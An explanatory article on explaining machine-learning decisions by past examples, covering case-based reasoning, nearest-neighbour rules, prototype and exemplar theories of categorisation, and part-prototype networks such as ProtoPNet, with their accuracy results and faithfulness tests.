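# Explaining machine-learning models by past examples: prototypes, nearest neighbours and analogy

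## What does it mean to explain a decision by past examples?

A financial consultant advising on a difficult loan application remembers an earlier company that was in similar trouble, and she recommends refusal. When the applicant asks why, she points to that company. Her reason is a precedent rather than a rule or a list of weighted factors. The applicant can dispute it as people usually dispute precedents, by arguing that the two companies differ in ways that matter.

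Example-based explanation is an attempt to explain a machine-learning model's output by showing one or more past cases. A case is a past situation that someone has stored, or that a model has learned from, together with its outcome or label, such as a borrower who defaulted or a photograph labelled "sparrow". Other methods point to parts of the input instead. A saliency map, for instance, colours the pixels that counted most towards an image's classification, whereas an example-based explanation shows a past image beside the one being classified.

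### Case-based reasoning

In *Case-Based Reasoning*, Aamodt and Plaza (1994) use the consultant as one example of solving a new problem by retrieving similar past cases and reusing or adapting their solutions. Researchers had been building this method, called case-based reasoning, into computer programs since the early 1980s. Part of its appeal was psychological. Aamodt and Plaza cite studies in which people learning to solve problems used past cases as models, and others in which experts also relied on them.

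They divide the process into four steps: retrieve, reuse, revise and retain. They illustrate each step with another example, a physician whose patient reminds him of someone he treated two weeks ago.

1. Retrieve: the physician picks out the features of the new patient that matter and finds the past patient who matches them best.
2. Reuse: he carries the earlier diagnosis and treatment over to the new patient.
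3. Revise: he sees whether the treatment works and repairs it if it does not. For a computer program this test usually takes place outside the program, and in medicine the result can take months to arrive.
4. Retain: he remembers what was useful in the episode, failures included, so that it is there for the next patient.

When the task is only to label something, the program copies the old case's label and ignores any remaining differences, which Aamodt and Plaza call a trivial type of reuse. If the differences matter, the program has to change the old solution to allow for them, which is called adaptation. Either way, the past case normally comes from the same field as the new one (patients are compared with patients, loans with loans), whereas most research on analogy concerns comparisons between fields.

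Some early applications of this kind of reasoning were in jobs where a precedent may well be the best reason anyone can offer for a decision. Lockheed, for example, had to load aircraft parts into a large oven so that parts with different heating needs could share a batch. There was no theory of how to do this and there were few general rules, and only a few experienced people knew how. The company therefore built a program around records of loads that had worked and loads that had not, and it went into regular use in the autumn of 1990.

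The weak point is retrieval. Aamodt and Plaza remark that the physician's reminder is worth acting on only if shared symptoms prompted it and not, say, shared hair colour. A person may see at a glance which similarities matter, but a program needs a measure of similarity that someone or something has to supply.

### Nearest neighbours and the measure of similarity

The nearest neighbour of a new input is the stored case at the smallest distance from it, under a stated measure of distance. The nearest-neighbour rule gives the input the label of that case, and a common variant takes a vote among the few nearest cases. *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification* (Cover and Hart, 1967) analysed the rule mathematically. The rule is about the simplest form of case-based reasoning, and its decisions can be explained without any extra method, because each input gets its label from the nearest case.

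Suppose a lender compares a loan applicant with two past borrowers on income and debt. Borrower A, who repaid, has the same debt as the applicant and an income that differs by 1 unit. Borrower B, who defaulted, has the same income as the applicant and a debt that differs by 2 units. If distance is the sum of the differences, A is at distance 1 and B is at distance 2. A is nearer, so the lender approves the loan and can say that someone very like the applicant repaid.

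Now count income three times:

distance = 3 × (difference in income) + 1 × (difference in debt)

A moves out to distance 3, while B stays at 2. B is now nearest, so the lender refuses the loan and can say that someone very like the applicant defaulted. The facts about all three people are the same, but the decision and its explanation have both changed, and the new explanation sounds as good as the old one. The factor of three could be unintentional, since recording income in units a third of the size has the same effect. The measure of similarity is therefore part of what needs explaining. "Because A repaid" is true of the first decision, but it leaves out why A was the borrower to look at.

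The nearest-neighbour rule has a mathematical guarantee, but it does not help to choose between the two weightings. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recalls the 1967 proof that with unlimited past cases, the rule errs at most twice as often as the best possible rule. If a lender who knew all the underlying statistics would still misjudge 5 applicants in 100, the nearest-neighbour lender would misjudge no more than 10. With unlimited cases, some past borrower is practically identical to the applicant, however income is weighted. But when a lender has only two borrowers on file, or two thousand who differ in fifty respects, the nearest one may not be near, and which one is nearest depends on the weights.

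Designers of early case-based programs often defined the measure of similarity by hand. CASEY, a program for diagnosing heart failure, looked up past patients mainly by the internal states of the heart that would explain their symptoms, and used the symptoms only as a secondary guide. Two patients with different symptoms could count as similar because they had the same underlying problem. This required a medical model of the heart, written in advance by people.

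A neural network arrives at something comparable by training. It passes an input through a series of layers, each of which turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, or vector. The space of these internal vectors is the network's latent space, and the distance between two vectors in it can serve as a measure of similarity. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, a survey of the field, trace one standard version to Caruana and colleagues, who took the last layer before the output and measured the straight-line distance there:

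distance(x, x′) = ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖

Here x and x′ are the two inputs and h(x) is the vector that the layer produces for x. Two photographs of the same bird, one shifted slightly to the left, can differ at nearly every pixel and still lie close together in latent space if training has made the network insensitive to the shift. Poché and colleagues, citing work by Hanawa and others, point out that one can learn something about the data from neighbours by raw input, but little about the model's inner workings. Neighbours in latent space do depend on the model, but nobody can read off how their similarity is measured. The lender's factor of three was visible, whereas a latent space may have hundreds of unnamed dimensions.

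### Prototypes and remembered instances

Psychologists have long argued over a similar question about people. When someone recognises a robin as a bird, what do they compare it with?

One way to explain a decision by example is to show a typical member of the category, such as a typical bird. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch, in *Principles of Categorization*, argued that categories tend to be defined by prototypes, which have the attributes most representative of things inside the category and least representative of things outside it. Rosch and Mervis report that people can reliably rate how well a member fits their idea of a category, and that these ratings predict how they perform on a number of tasks. According to the textbook chapter *Nature of Categories*, people learn typical members first and are quicker to confirm that they belong. It also notes that people are unsure whether things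 far enough from the prototype belong at all, such as whether a rug is furniture.

Rosch warned against concluding that people compare each new animal with an average bird stored in their heads. Her principles concern the categories of a culture, and she did not offer them as a model of how adults' minds process those categories. Other psychologists did claim that people store such averages, and they had evidence. After learning to sort a set of patterns, people classify the central pattern, which they have never seen, almost as quickly and accurately as the patterns they trained on. Some days later, they have forgotten more about the training patterns than about the central one.

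Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people classify a new item by recalling instances that resemble it, which they describe as "a device for reasoning by analogy". They thought that neither finding required a stored average. An unseen central pattern is classified well because it resembles many remembered instances. To calculate the similarity of two items, they give each dimension a value between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect match, and multiply the values. Because the values are multiplied, a single difference can outweigh any number of resemblances. For example, a mannequin resembles a person in many ways, but people don't mistake it for one. The probability of choosing a category is the new item's summed similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its summed similarity to all remembered items.

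A small example, adapted from theirs, illustrates the rule. Someone has learned to classify four figures. Two large red triangles and two large red circles belong to category A, while two small red triangles and a single small blue circle belong to category B. The person now sees a single small red triangle. Each mismatch multiplies the similarity by 0.5. The new figure differs from the two small red triangles only in number, which gives a similarity of 0.5, and from the blue circle in colour and form, which gives 0.25. The similarities to the two members of A are 0.25 and 0.125. Category B has 0.75 of a total of 1.125, so the person answers B with a probability of two thirds. If the person had never paid attention to size, mismatches in size would not reduce similarity. The similarities for A would then rise to 0.5 and 0.25, and both answers would be equally likely. Attention to size thus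 plays the same role as the weight on income in the example of the borrowers.

In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer found that their theory fitted people's choices consistently better than theories in which each dimension adds separate evidence, including prototype theory. Robert Nosofsky and others developed the model further in the 1980s, and theories of this kind are called exemplar theories.

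Machines can be built to work either way. A nearest-neighbour program keeps its cases, while a prototype network learns a small number of representative cases, or parts of cases, and compares new inputs with those. An explanation can therefore compare the applicant with a summary, the typical defaulter, or with a single record, such as borrower B's. Someone can look up that record and perhaps find that it is a poor comparison.

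### The kinds of example a system can show

Examples other than similar cases and prototypes can also explain a decision. Poché and colleagues sort example-based explanations by how the example, the new input and the model are related. The loan column in the table below is only illustrative and assumes that the model has refused the applicant.

| Kind of example | What it is | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
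| Similar case | The closest past case, under some measure | A borrower with almost the same income and debts, whom the model also refuses |
| Prototype | A case that stands for many others | A typical defaulter |
| Atypical case, or "criticism" | A case that the prototypes represent badly | A defaulter with a high income and no debts |
| Counterfactual | The closest case to which the model gives a different answer | The most similar borrower whom the model would approve |
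| Influential training example | A training case whose removal would change the model's output most | A past default without which the model would have approved the loan |

These kinds of example are easy to confuse, and the same borrower could appear in more than one row. An influential example, though, may not look much like the applicant, because influence concerns a case's effect on training. The usual way to estimate that effect is with influence functions, which approximate the result of removing a case without retraining the model. They give extra weight to cases that the model fits badly, so outliers can rank highest. People often select prototypes from the data without using the model, and such prototypes describe the bank's customers, not its model. Showing the applicant a similar case as support will confuse her if the model gives that case a different answer from hers.

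### Whether the example is the real reason

A built-in explanation consists of the quantities that the model used to decide. The nearest-neighbour lender has one. Its program found borrower A, read off "repaid" and approved the loan, so showing A to the applicant shows her part of how the decision was made. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate method used after the model is trained. For example, a bank might train an ordinary neural network, which doesn't store a list of borrowers or look any up when it runs, and then add a second program that searches the old files for cases to show alongside each decision.

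A post-hoc explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the model's output. An explanation can be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful. (Some researchers, including Poché and colleagues, instead call an example plausible when it looks realistic.) Suppose the bank's network refuses the applicant because of her postcode, regardless of her income and debts. The second program searches by income and debt and finds a borrower with nearly the same figures who defaulted. The loan officer finds this persuasive, and perhaps the applicant does too. But it is the wrong explanation for the refusal, because the network would still refuse her if she doubled her income and cleared her debts.

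An explanation can mislead without anyone intending it to. In *Evaluating CBR Explanation Capabilities*, Gates and Leake distinguish transparency, which is understanding how the system produced its answer, from justification, which is understanding why the answer is a good one. They describe a system by Doyle, Cunningham and Walsh that advised on hospital admission and discharge, and supported its advice with a selected past patient who was not necessarily the nearest one. Doyle and colleagues asked 14 experts whether the nearest patient or the selected one explained the decision better. That is a sensible question if the aim is justification, since the nearest patient may not support the advice well. But if another patient's record produced the advice, the selected patient shows a doctor little about where the advice came from.

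Building the explanation into the model removes this danger, but viewers can still misunderstand why the model treats two cases as similar. Poché and colleagues describe a viewer who sees two objects that are both red and round, and concludes that colour made them similar when the model had used shape. The example may be the one the model used, but the viewer will still be surprised when the model groups a green ball with the red one. The remedy would be to explain the similarity as well as show the example. Hardly anyone has tested whether such explanations work. Gates and Leake reviewed sixteen projects on explaining case-based systems and knew of only one method of this kind that researchers had tested on people, in a study with two experts in drug design.

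## How can a neural network be built to decide by comparison with prototypes?

The bank in the earlier example could drop its second program, and avoid giving applicants the wrong reason for a refusal, if it used a network designed so that it can decide only by comparing the input with examples. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues at Duke University did much of the early work on such networks, and most of it concerns photographs, especially of birds and cars.

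### The argument for building the explanation in

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers a rule under which nobody could use an incomprehensible model for certain serious decisions if a comprehensible one performed equally well, even with an explanation added afterwards. Her main reason is that a post-hoc explanation, by which she means a second, simpler model that imitates the first, must be wrong somewhere. If it imitated the first perfectly, one could use it to make the decisions and discard the original. If it agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and the person reading it cannot tell which cases those are.

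Even if a second model reproduces the first model's predictions, it can give a wrong explanation of them. Rudin imagines a model that uses someone's age and criminal record to predict whether the police will arrest them again. Age and criminal record are correlated with race in the data she has worked with, so a second model that used race could reproduce many of the same predictions. An explanation based on the second model would then attribute a defendant's prediction to his race, although the first model did not use race. Rudin believes that the news organisation ProPublica made a mistake of this kind when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use.

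Rudin rejects as a myth the common objection that comprehensible models are less accurate, and her evidence is good for data that come as a table of meaningful facts. Three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the choice of algorithm changed the accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained much more by understanding its models, because that helped it find and correct errors in the data.

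Photographs are harder because a single pixel means nothing by itself. Rudin accepts that deep networks brought major gains on such data, and claims only that some forms of interpretability can be built into them without losing accuracy.

Rudin's argument about faithfulness shows that a post-hoc explanation cannot be complete, but one of her own examples suggests that an incomplete explanation can still be true and useful. A network for reading X-rays had learned to rely on the word "portable", which was printed on some of the images and indicated the type of equipment. She remarks that even a post-hoc explanation would have revealed this. Conversely, "Vector 812 was at distance 0.02 from vector 49" might be a faithful account of how a network classified a bird, but it would be useless to a birdwatcher. So the designer has to make the comparison part of the computation and also find a way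 to show people what is being compared.

### Prototypes of whole cases

Kim, Rudin and Shah had proposed a solution in 2014 for data with readable features. Their Bayesian Case Model sorts cases into groups and describes each group by one real case and that case's most important features. A group of recipes might be represented by one recipe, with a few ingredients marked as important. The marks show the viewer which resemblances count, unlike a bare example. However, somebody has to supply named features, such as ingredients.

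Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, applied the idea to images, where the network has to learn its own features. They used an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together: an encoder that compresses an image into a short vector, and a decoder that reconstructs an approximation of the image from that vector. For handwritten digits, the encoder reduced 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The system also learned 15 prototypes, each also a list of 40 numbers. To classify a digit, it measured the squared distance from the encoded digit to every prototype, then scored each class by multiplying the distances by learned weights and adding them up. Since a prototype had the same form as an encoded image, the decoder could turn it into a picture.

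Training for accuracy alone could leave the prototypes anywhere in latent space, including places that the decoder would turn into meaningless images. Li and colleagues therefore added two terms to the quantity that training minimises. The first pulls every prototype towards at least one encoded training image, and the second pulls every encoded training image towards at least one prototype. They tested both terms on the task of identifying which of eleven angles a computer-drawn car is seen from. Without the first term, the prototypes no longer looked like cars. Without the second, some prototypes resembled one another and the set did not fully represent the data.

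The network was almost as accurate as an ordinary convolutional network (the standard type for images, which applies the same small filters all over the picture). It classified 99.22% of the test digits correctly, against 99.23% for the ordinary network. On the cars, it scored 93.5% against 94.2%. The researchers could see that colour played no part in judging the angle, because the car prototypes all came out in the same average colour.

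The digit network worked more by ruling out answers than by "this looks like that". Most of the weights that mattered were strongly negative, so being far from a prototypical 0 counted heavily against the answer 0. The same happened for the other digits, until only one answer had a reasonable score. One prototype looked like a 2, but distance from it counted even more against 7 and 8 than against 2, so anyone who saw the picture without the weights would have misunderstood its role.

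The larger problem was the decoder, which could draw digits and simple cars but, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That*, failed to produce realistic prototypes when trained on natural photographs. The prototypes also stood for whole images, whereas someone explaining to a birdwatcher why a bird is a clay-coloured sparrow would probably point to its head and wing bars.

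### How ProtoPNet classifies a photograph

Chen and colleagues dealt with both problems in the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, presented at NeurIPS in 2019. It is the original part-prototype network, a type of network that classifies an input by how closely its parts match learned prototypical parts. They trained it to recognise 200 bird species, with ten prototypes for each, or 2,000 in all. It classifies a photograph in five steps.

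1. *Feature grid.* An ordinary convolutional network turns the photograph, which is 224 pixels wide and high, into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell corresponds to a patch of the photograph and contains a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version.
2. *Prototype layer.* Each prototype is a vector of the same length as those in the cells. The network calculates the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 cells.
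3. *Similarity.* It converts every distance into a score that is high when the distance is small. In the formula, ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero:

   similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

4. *Maximum.* For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. This measures how strongly the part is present somewhere in the picture.
5. *Weighted sum.* For each species, it multiplies the 2,000 scores by that species' weights and adds up the results. A standard function called softmax then turns the 200 totals into probabilities.

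The explanation consists of the same quantities. The 49 scores for a prototype, stretched to the size of the photograph, form a heat map showing where it matches. The viewer sees the matching region, the prototype, the score and the points it added to the total, whereas a saliency map shows only a region. Rudin gives the example of a dog picture in which nearly the same regions were highlighted to explain why it might be a Siberian husky and why it might be a flute.

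Chen and colleagues illustrate the steps with a photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow. One prototype is the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, and its best match in the photograph scores 3.954. Another is the head of a Brewer's sparrow, and its best match scores 1.447. They do not give a value for ε, but if it is 0.0001, the formula can be solved for the distances:

- 3.954 = log((d² + 1) / (d² + 0.0001)) gives d² ≈ 0.02
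- 1.447 = log((d² + 1) / (d² + 0.0001)) gives d² ≈ 0.31

Any smaller ε gives the same two figures after rounding, and so does one ten times as large. Both heads are close matches. Each vector has at least 128 numbers between 0 and 1, so a squared distance could in principle exceed 100. The logarithm spreads out the scores for small distances, where the differences between similar sparrows lie. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match would score 9.21 and a squared distance of 1 would score 0.69.

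The scores then go through the weights of the last layer. For most of the training, the weight between a prototype and its own species is 1, and the weight between a prototype and any other species is −0.5. With these weights, the two heads contribute as follows:

| Prototype | Score | Points for clay-coloured sparrow | Points for Brewer's sparrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of clay-coloured sparrow | 3.954 | 3.954 | −1.977 |
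| Head of Brewer's sparrow | 1.447 | −0.724 | 1.447 |
| Both together | | 3.230 | −0.530 |

The last stage of training adjusts the weights and pushes most of the negative ones towards zero. The clay-coloured head then adds about 4 points to the clay-coloured sparrow, the Brewer's head adds about 1.4 to the Brewer's sparrow, and neither subtracts much. The remaining prototypes add their points in the same way. In the illustration, the clay-coloured sparrow totals 27.895, and the highest of the four other species shown, the cardinal, totals 5.662. Softmax compares exponentials of the totals, so the sparrow comes out several billion times as probable as the cardinal.

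Chen and colleagues give the final weights for a different bird, a red-bellied woodpecker. Its three best-matching prototypes have weights of 1.180, 1.127 and 1.108, all slightly above the starting value. The best match, on the head, has a score of 6.499, which is multiplied by its weight of 1.180 to give 7.669 points. The three prototypes together contribute 16.9 of the 32.7 points for the species, so a person who sees only these matches sees about half of the reason for the total. The rest comes from prototypes that the figure leaves out. In *Tell me why*, Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2025) found that such displays often account for less than half of the score, and they propose printing the percentage on every display.

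### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

The training photographs have labels for the species but none for heads or wings, so the network has to learn which parts of a bird to use. Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages, which they can repeat.

The first stage adjusts the convolutional network and the prototypes together, while the weights of the last layer stay fixed at 1 and −0.5. Training minimises a cost with three terms:

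cost = CrsEnt + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

CrsEnt is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong classifications, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the importance of the other two terms. Clst is the cluster cost and Sep is the separation cost:

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ [smallest ‖z − p‖² for patches z of image i and prototypes p of its own class]

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ [smallest ‖z − p‖² for patches z of image i and prototypes p of any other class]

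For each of the n training images, the cluster cost finds the smallest squared distance between any of the image's patches and any prototype of the correct species, then averages the results. Making it smaller ensures that every picture of a sparrow has some patch that resembles a sparrow prototype. The separation cost does the same with the prototypes of all the wrong species but has a minus sign, so making it smaller pushes the patches away from them. If the sparrow in the example were a training image and the two heads were its closest matches, it would contribute 0.02 to the average in the cluster cost and −0.31 to the average in the separation cost.

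The separation cost was new, and it affects what kinds of parts the network learns. An eye that looked the same in every species would be easy to find in every sparrow, so the cluster cost would be low. But it would also match birds of other species, which the separation cost penalises. The fixed weight of −0.5 also discourages such prototypes, since a match with another species' prototype lowers the correct species' score. The learned prototypes should therefore be distinctive of their species.

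At the end of the first stage, a prototype is still only a list of numbers, and it may lie at a point in latent space that no real picture occupies. The second stage, projection, replaces it with the nearest vector that the network computes for a patch of a training photograph of the same species:

p ← the patch vector z, from training images of p's class, with the smallest ‖z − p‖

After projection, the prototype is identical to the vector of one patch in one photograph. The researchers no longer need a decoder to show someone the prototype, because they can show the patch itself. They run the photograph through the network, find the region that the prototype matches best, and cut out the smallest rectangle around the top 5% of the heat map. In the terms of the old debate in psychology, the network now compares new birds with stored instances, although it stores only ten patches for each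 species.

Moving the prototypes could spoil the classifications learned in the first stage. Chen and colleagues prove that the move won't change a correct answer if the prototypes move only a little and the right species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, their formula requires a large lead of between 14 and 16 points, depending on how far the prototypes move. The red-bellied woodpecker finished just under 16 points ahead of the red-cockaded woodpecker, the only rival shown. The proof therefore gives reason to expect little damage on clear cases, but it doesn't cover close ones.

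The third stage keeps the prototypes fixed and adjusts only the weights of the last layer. It penalises every weight between a prototype and a species other than its own, which drives most of these weights close to zero. This is meant to stop the network from classifying by elimination, as the digit network did, because "it has a sparrow's head" is easier to check against a picture than "it does not have a gull's foot". This stage also improves accuracy.

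Some prototypes are pieces of background. Their nearest training patches tend to come from many different species, so a program can detect and delete them.

### Accuracy in 2019

Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six existing convolutional networks and compared each version with the ordinary network, trained on the same photographs. The photographs were cropped to the bird. These are the percentages of test images classified correctly:

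| Base network | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

The prototypes raised accuracy for the two oldest networks and lowered it for the other four, by at most 3.5 percentage points. On a set of photographs of 196 car models, the difference was at most 3 points. This roughly matches Rudin's claim, though "without losing accuracy" would be too generous for the ResNet results.

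The researchers could recover the lost accuracy by adding the scores of three ProtoPNets together. The combination reached 84.8% on the cropped birds and 91.4% on the cars, where the best ordinary systems that they cite scored 86.5% (on uncropped birds) and 92.8%. As they point out, the combined model still decides by adding up prototype scores, but checking all of it would mean looking at three times as many prototypes. Accuracy was lower on full photographs, where three single networks scored between 72.7% and 75.7% and their combination scored 80.8%.

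### What later designs changed

ProtoPNet gives every class the same number of prototypes and never shares them between classes. Many are therefore redundant, because a feature such as a red breast may distinguish a group of species rather than a single one. A list of 2,000 prototypes is also too long for anyone to inspect. *This looks like what?*, a survey of the field (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), describes how several later designs tried to deal with these problems.

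ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. At each branching point, the network tests whether one prototypical part is present in the image and follows the matching branch. The explanation is the path through the tree, much like an identification key in a field guide. Classes share the prototypes near the top, and the whole tree needs about 200 prototypes to classify the 200 bird species.

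ProtoPool keeps the weighted sum but takes its prototypes from a pool shared between classes, so two similar car models can use the same headlight prototype. During training, the network learns the prototypes and which classes they belong to at the same time.

PIP-Net is designed to base each decision on very few prototypes. Its training penalizes the number of prototypes in use and includes a preliminary phase in which the network learns, without labels, to give matching patches the same prototype. Turbé and colleagues count about four prototypes for a typical bird in PIP-Net, compared with ten in ProtoPNet.

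PIP-Net can also abstain when it finds nothing it recognises in an image. ProtoPNet's softmax always produces probabilities that add up to 1, so a network trained on 200 bird species would spread those probabilities over the species even for a photograph of a teapot. PIP-Net has only positive weights in its last layer, and a class scores only if some of its prototypes are present in the image. If no prototypes are present, every class has a score near zero, and the system can use this to abstain.

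ProtoViT changes the shape of the prototypes. A rectangular patch may contain an eye, part of a beak and some sky, so the viewer has to guess which of these mattered. ProtoViT breaks a prototype into smaller pieces that can shift position, and discards the irrelevant ones. It is built on a vision transformer, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and computes the vector for each patch using information from all the others.

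Turbé and colleagues built their system, ProtoFM, on a vision foundation model, a network already trained on a vast number of images to serve many purposes. They left that model unchanged and trained only a small addition, which contains the prototypes and has about 1.3 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). ProtoFM needs 74 prototypes for the birds and uses about six of them per decision.

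ProtoFM also drops projection. Its prototypes are free vectors, and the researchers illustrate each one with several training patches that lie close to it. They argue that a prototype tied to a single patch fits neither the prototype theory nor the exemplar theory of human concepts. They may be right about people, but this makes the pictures a less exact part of the explanation, although the scores and weights are still built in. The patch that ProtoPNet displays has exactly the vector that the network used, whereas the patches that ProtoFM displays are only neighbours of a vector that belongs to no picture.

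*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) goes further by fixing the prototypes before training instead of learning them. It gives each class five directions in latent space, all at right angles to one another and to those of every other class. Training then teaches the network to send distinctive parts of a bird or car along the directions of its class. Because the prototypes cannot drift together, the network no longer needs the separate training stages and extra loss terms. The method can still show which region of an image produced each score, and regions of other images that did the same. But a direction chosen in advance is not a past case, so the explanation changes from "this looks like that" to something like "this scores highly on the third feature for sparrows".

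### Accuracy since 2025

Carretero and colleagues compare these designs on five standard collections of photographs. The first row is for ConvNeXt-Tiny, an ordinary convolutional network, and the figures are percentages of test images classified correctly:

| Network | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny (no prototypes) | 84.2 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 95.6 |
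| ProtoPNet | 79.2 | 86.1 | 80.9 | 77.4 | 92.1 |
| ProtoTree | 82.2 | 86.6 | 75.0 | 58.9 | 17.5 |
| ProtoPool | 85.5 | 88.9 | 80.8 | 71.7 | 92.7 |
| PIP-Net | 84.3 | 88.2 | 92.0 | 80.8 | 91.8 |
| OPAL | 85.6 | 90.3 | 92.8 | 86.9 | 96.1 |

ProtoPool and PIP-Net do as well as the ordinary network on birds and cars, the subjects on which most of these designs were developed. On dog breeds, they fall behind by 13.6 and 4.5 points respectively. ProtoTree almost completely fails on flowers, as other researchers have also observed. Only OPAL beats the ordinary network on all five collections, and it was proposed in the same paper that reports the comparison. The designs are probably not compared on equal terms either. ProtoPNet's 79.2% on birds is the figure it achieved with ResNet-34 in 2019, so some of its deficit may be due to an older base network.

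Transformers and foundation models have raised accuracy somewhat. Turbé and colleagues report 85.8% on birds and 92.6% on cars for ProtoViT, and 86.3% and 92.4% for ProtoFM. ProtoFM uses the foundation model DINOv2, and the simplest alternative, training a single layer of weights on DINOv2's output, scored 89.6% on birds and 88.2% on cars in their comparison. The prototypes therefore seem to lower accuracy by about 3 points on birds and raise it by about 4 on cars. The gain on cars depends on a low baseline, however, because *DINO-QPM* (2026) reports 87.9% on birds and 91.7% on cars for a single layer on DINOv2, which would put ProtoFM about 2 points behind on birds and less than 1 ahead on cars.

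Retraining the underlying network for the task can raise accuracy, but it can also make the prototypes worse. *DisParQ* (2026) reports that ProtoQuant, another prototype method, reaches 87.0% accuracy on cropped images of birds after such retraining, but that its prototypes then correspond less well to parts of objects. PIP-Net's prototypes also got worse when the researchers followed its official recipe and retrained part of the foundation model. On a collection of images with labelled parts, a score for how cleanly the prototypes pick out parts fell from 50.7 to 20.8.

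The number of prototypes involves a similar tension. ST-ProtoPNet, one of the most accurate designs that Turbé and colleagues list, scores 86.1% on birds with 8,000 prototypes, 40 of which bear on each decision. A long list is not always necessary. ProtoFM gets practically the same accuracy with 74 prototypes, although it uses a much more powerful base network. Nobody has a method for finding the right number in advance.

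### How far the approach has spread

In January 2026, Elhadri and colleagues searched leading journals and conferences for work on part-prototype networks published since 2019. They found 53 papers, 42 of them about images. Four deal with sequences such as sensor readings, two deal with text, and the other five each deal with a different kind of data. The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and has fallen since. Their search would miss papers that do not cite ProtoPNet, so the fall may be smaller than it looks, but they also suggest that the field may have stalled on its unsolved problems.

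Training a prototype network involves many stages and settings, and two runs on the same data can produce different prototypes, and so different explanations for the same photograph of a bird. The base networks usually accept small images, while a mammogram can have millions of pixels. It is also unclear what a "part" would be in a sensor reading or a piece of text. Even with photographs, the network may score two patches as very similar when people see no resemblance, and the score does not show why.

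Other limits follow from the way these networks add up evidence. ProtoPNet keeps only the best match for each prototype, so it cannot count how often a feature appears, and a bird with one wing bar can score as highly as a bird with two. The sum also has no term for how the parts are arranged. A head, a wing and a foot each add their points wherever they are in the picture, and the explanation does not show whether they fit together as a bird.

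## Does a prototype match tell the truth about the decision?

When ProtoPNet matches a photograph to the head of a clay-coloured sparrow, the viewer gets a score and two pictures. The score is part of the decision because it counts towards the sparrow's total. The pictures are supposed to show what the score measures, but the network computes the score by comparing two vectors, and nothing guarantees that those vectors record the bird's streaks, its colour or even its head. Someone who sees two streaked brown heads will assume that the network matched them for those features, and that can be wrong even when every number in the explanation is correct.

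### Similar to the network, similar to a person

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, turned this worry into a testable condition. They argue that for ProtoPNet's explanations to make sense to people, the network must rate two patches as similar if and only if a person would. Otherwise, the viewer would have to read the vectors to understand a match, which prototypes were meant to make unnecessary.

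The condition fails if the network gives a high similarity score to two patches that no person would find similar, or a low score to two that a person would. Hoffmann and colleagues designed an experiment for each case, using ProtoPNets trained on the same 200 bird species as the original ProtoPNet.

For the "head on stomach" experiment, they took a photograph that the network classified correctly and a prototype that it had matched in a sensible place, such as a head prototype on the bird's head. A program then altered the photograph in 40 small steps to increase this quantity:

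(average similarity to the prototype in a chosen wrong place) − (average similarity in the original place)

The program could change colour values only in the patches concerned, and by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, which is too little for people to notice. In one example, the network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, with a higher score than it had given the head, but still classified the species correctly. This breaks the condition in one direction, from network to person, because two patches that the network scored as very similar would not look very similar to a person.

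Hoffmann and colleagues tried the trick on 200 correctly classified photographs to see if they could move each of the five best-matching prototypes to an arbitrary wrong place. They succeeded with at least one of the five in 99.5% of the photographs for a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-18, and in 93.0% for one built on ResNet-34.

Ordinary photographs don't contain noise designed to mislead a network, and researchers already knew that such noise can make neural networks give wrong answers. Hoffmann and colleagues themselves don't find this result very surprising. The new finding is that the answer stayed right while the explanation became absurd, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed anything wrong.

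The other experiment needs no attacker. JPEG, a common image format, saves space by discarding detail, which leaves faint traces in the picture. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random, heavily compressed all the training photographs of those species and left the rest uncompressed. Something similar could happen by accident if a developer collected images from two sources. After training, they took test photographs of the compressed species and compared the network's scores with and without compression. Without it, the score of the best-matching prototype dropped sharply, although the two versions look almost the same to a person. This breaks the condition in the other direction, because images that a person finds similar can get very different scores from the network.

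The network appears to have depended heavily on the traces. Three ProtoPNets classified 80.2% to 82.1% of the test photographs correctly when these had the same compression as the training photographs, but only 44.8% to 49.6% of the original photographs. Half of the species had identical photographs in both tests, so the whole loss must have come from the other half, where accuracy fell by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

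The prototype pictures did not reveal any of this. With compressed photographs, they showed sensible matches between similar parts of birds, so a viewer would have had no reason to object. The patches looked similar to the viewer and received high similarity scores from the network, but for different reasons. This is a harder case than the two red, round objects, where the viewer could at least see both the colour and the shape. Removing the compression also changed which prototypes scored highest, so the network's explanation changed along with its scores.

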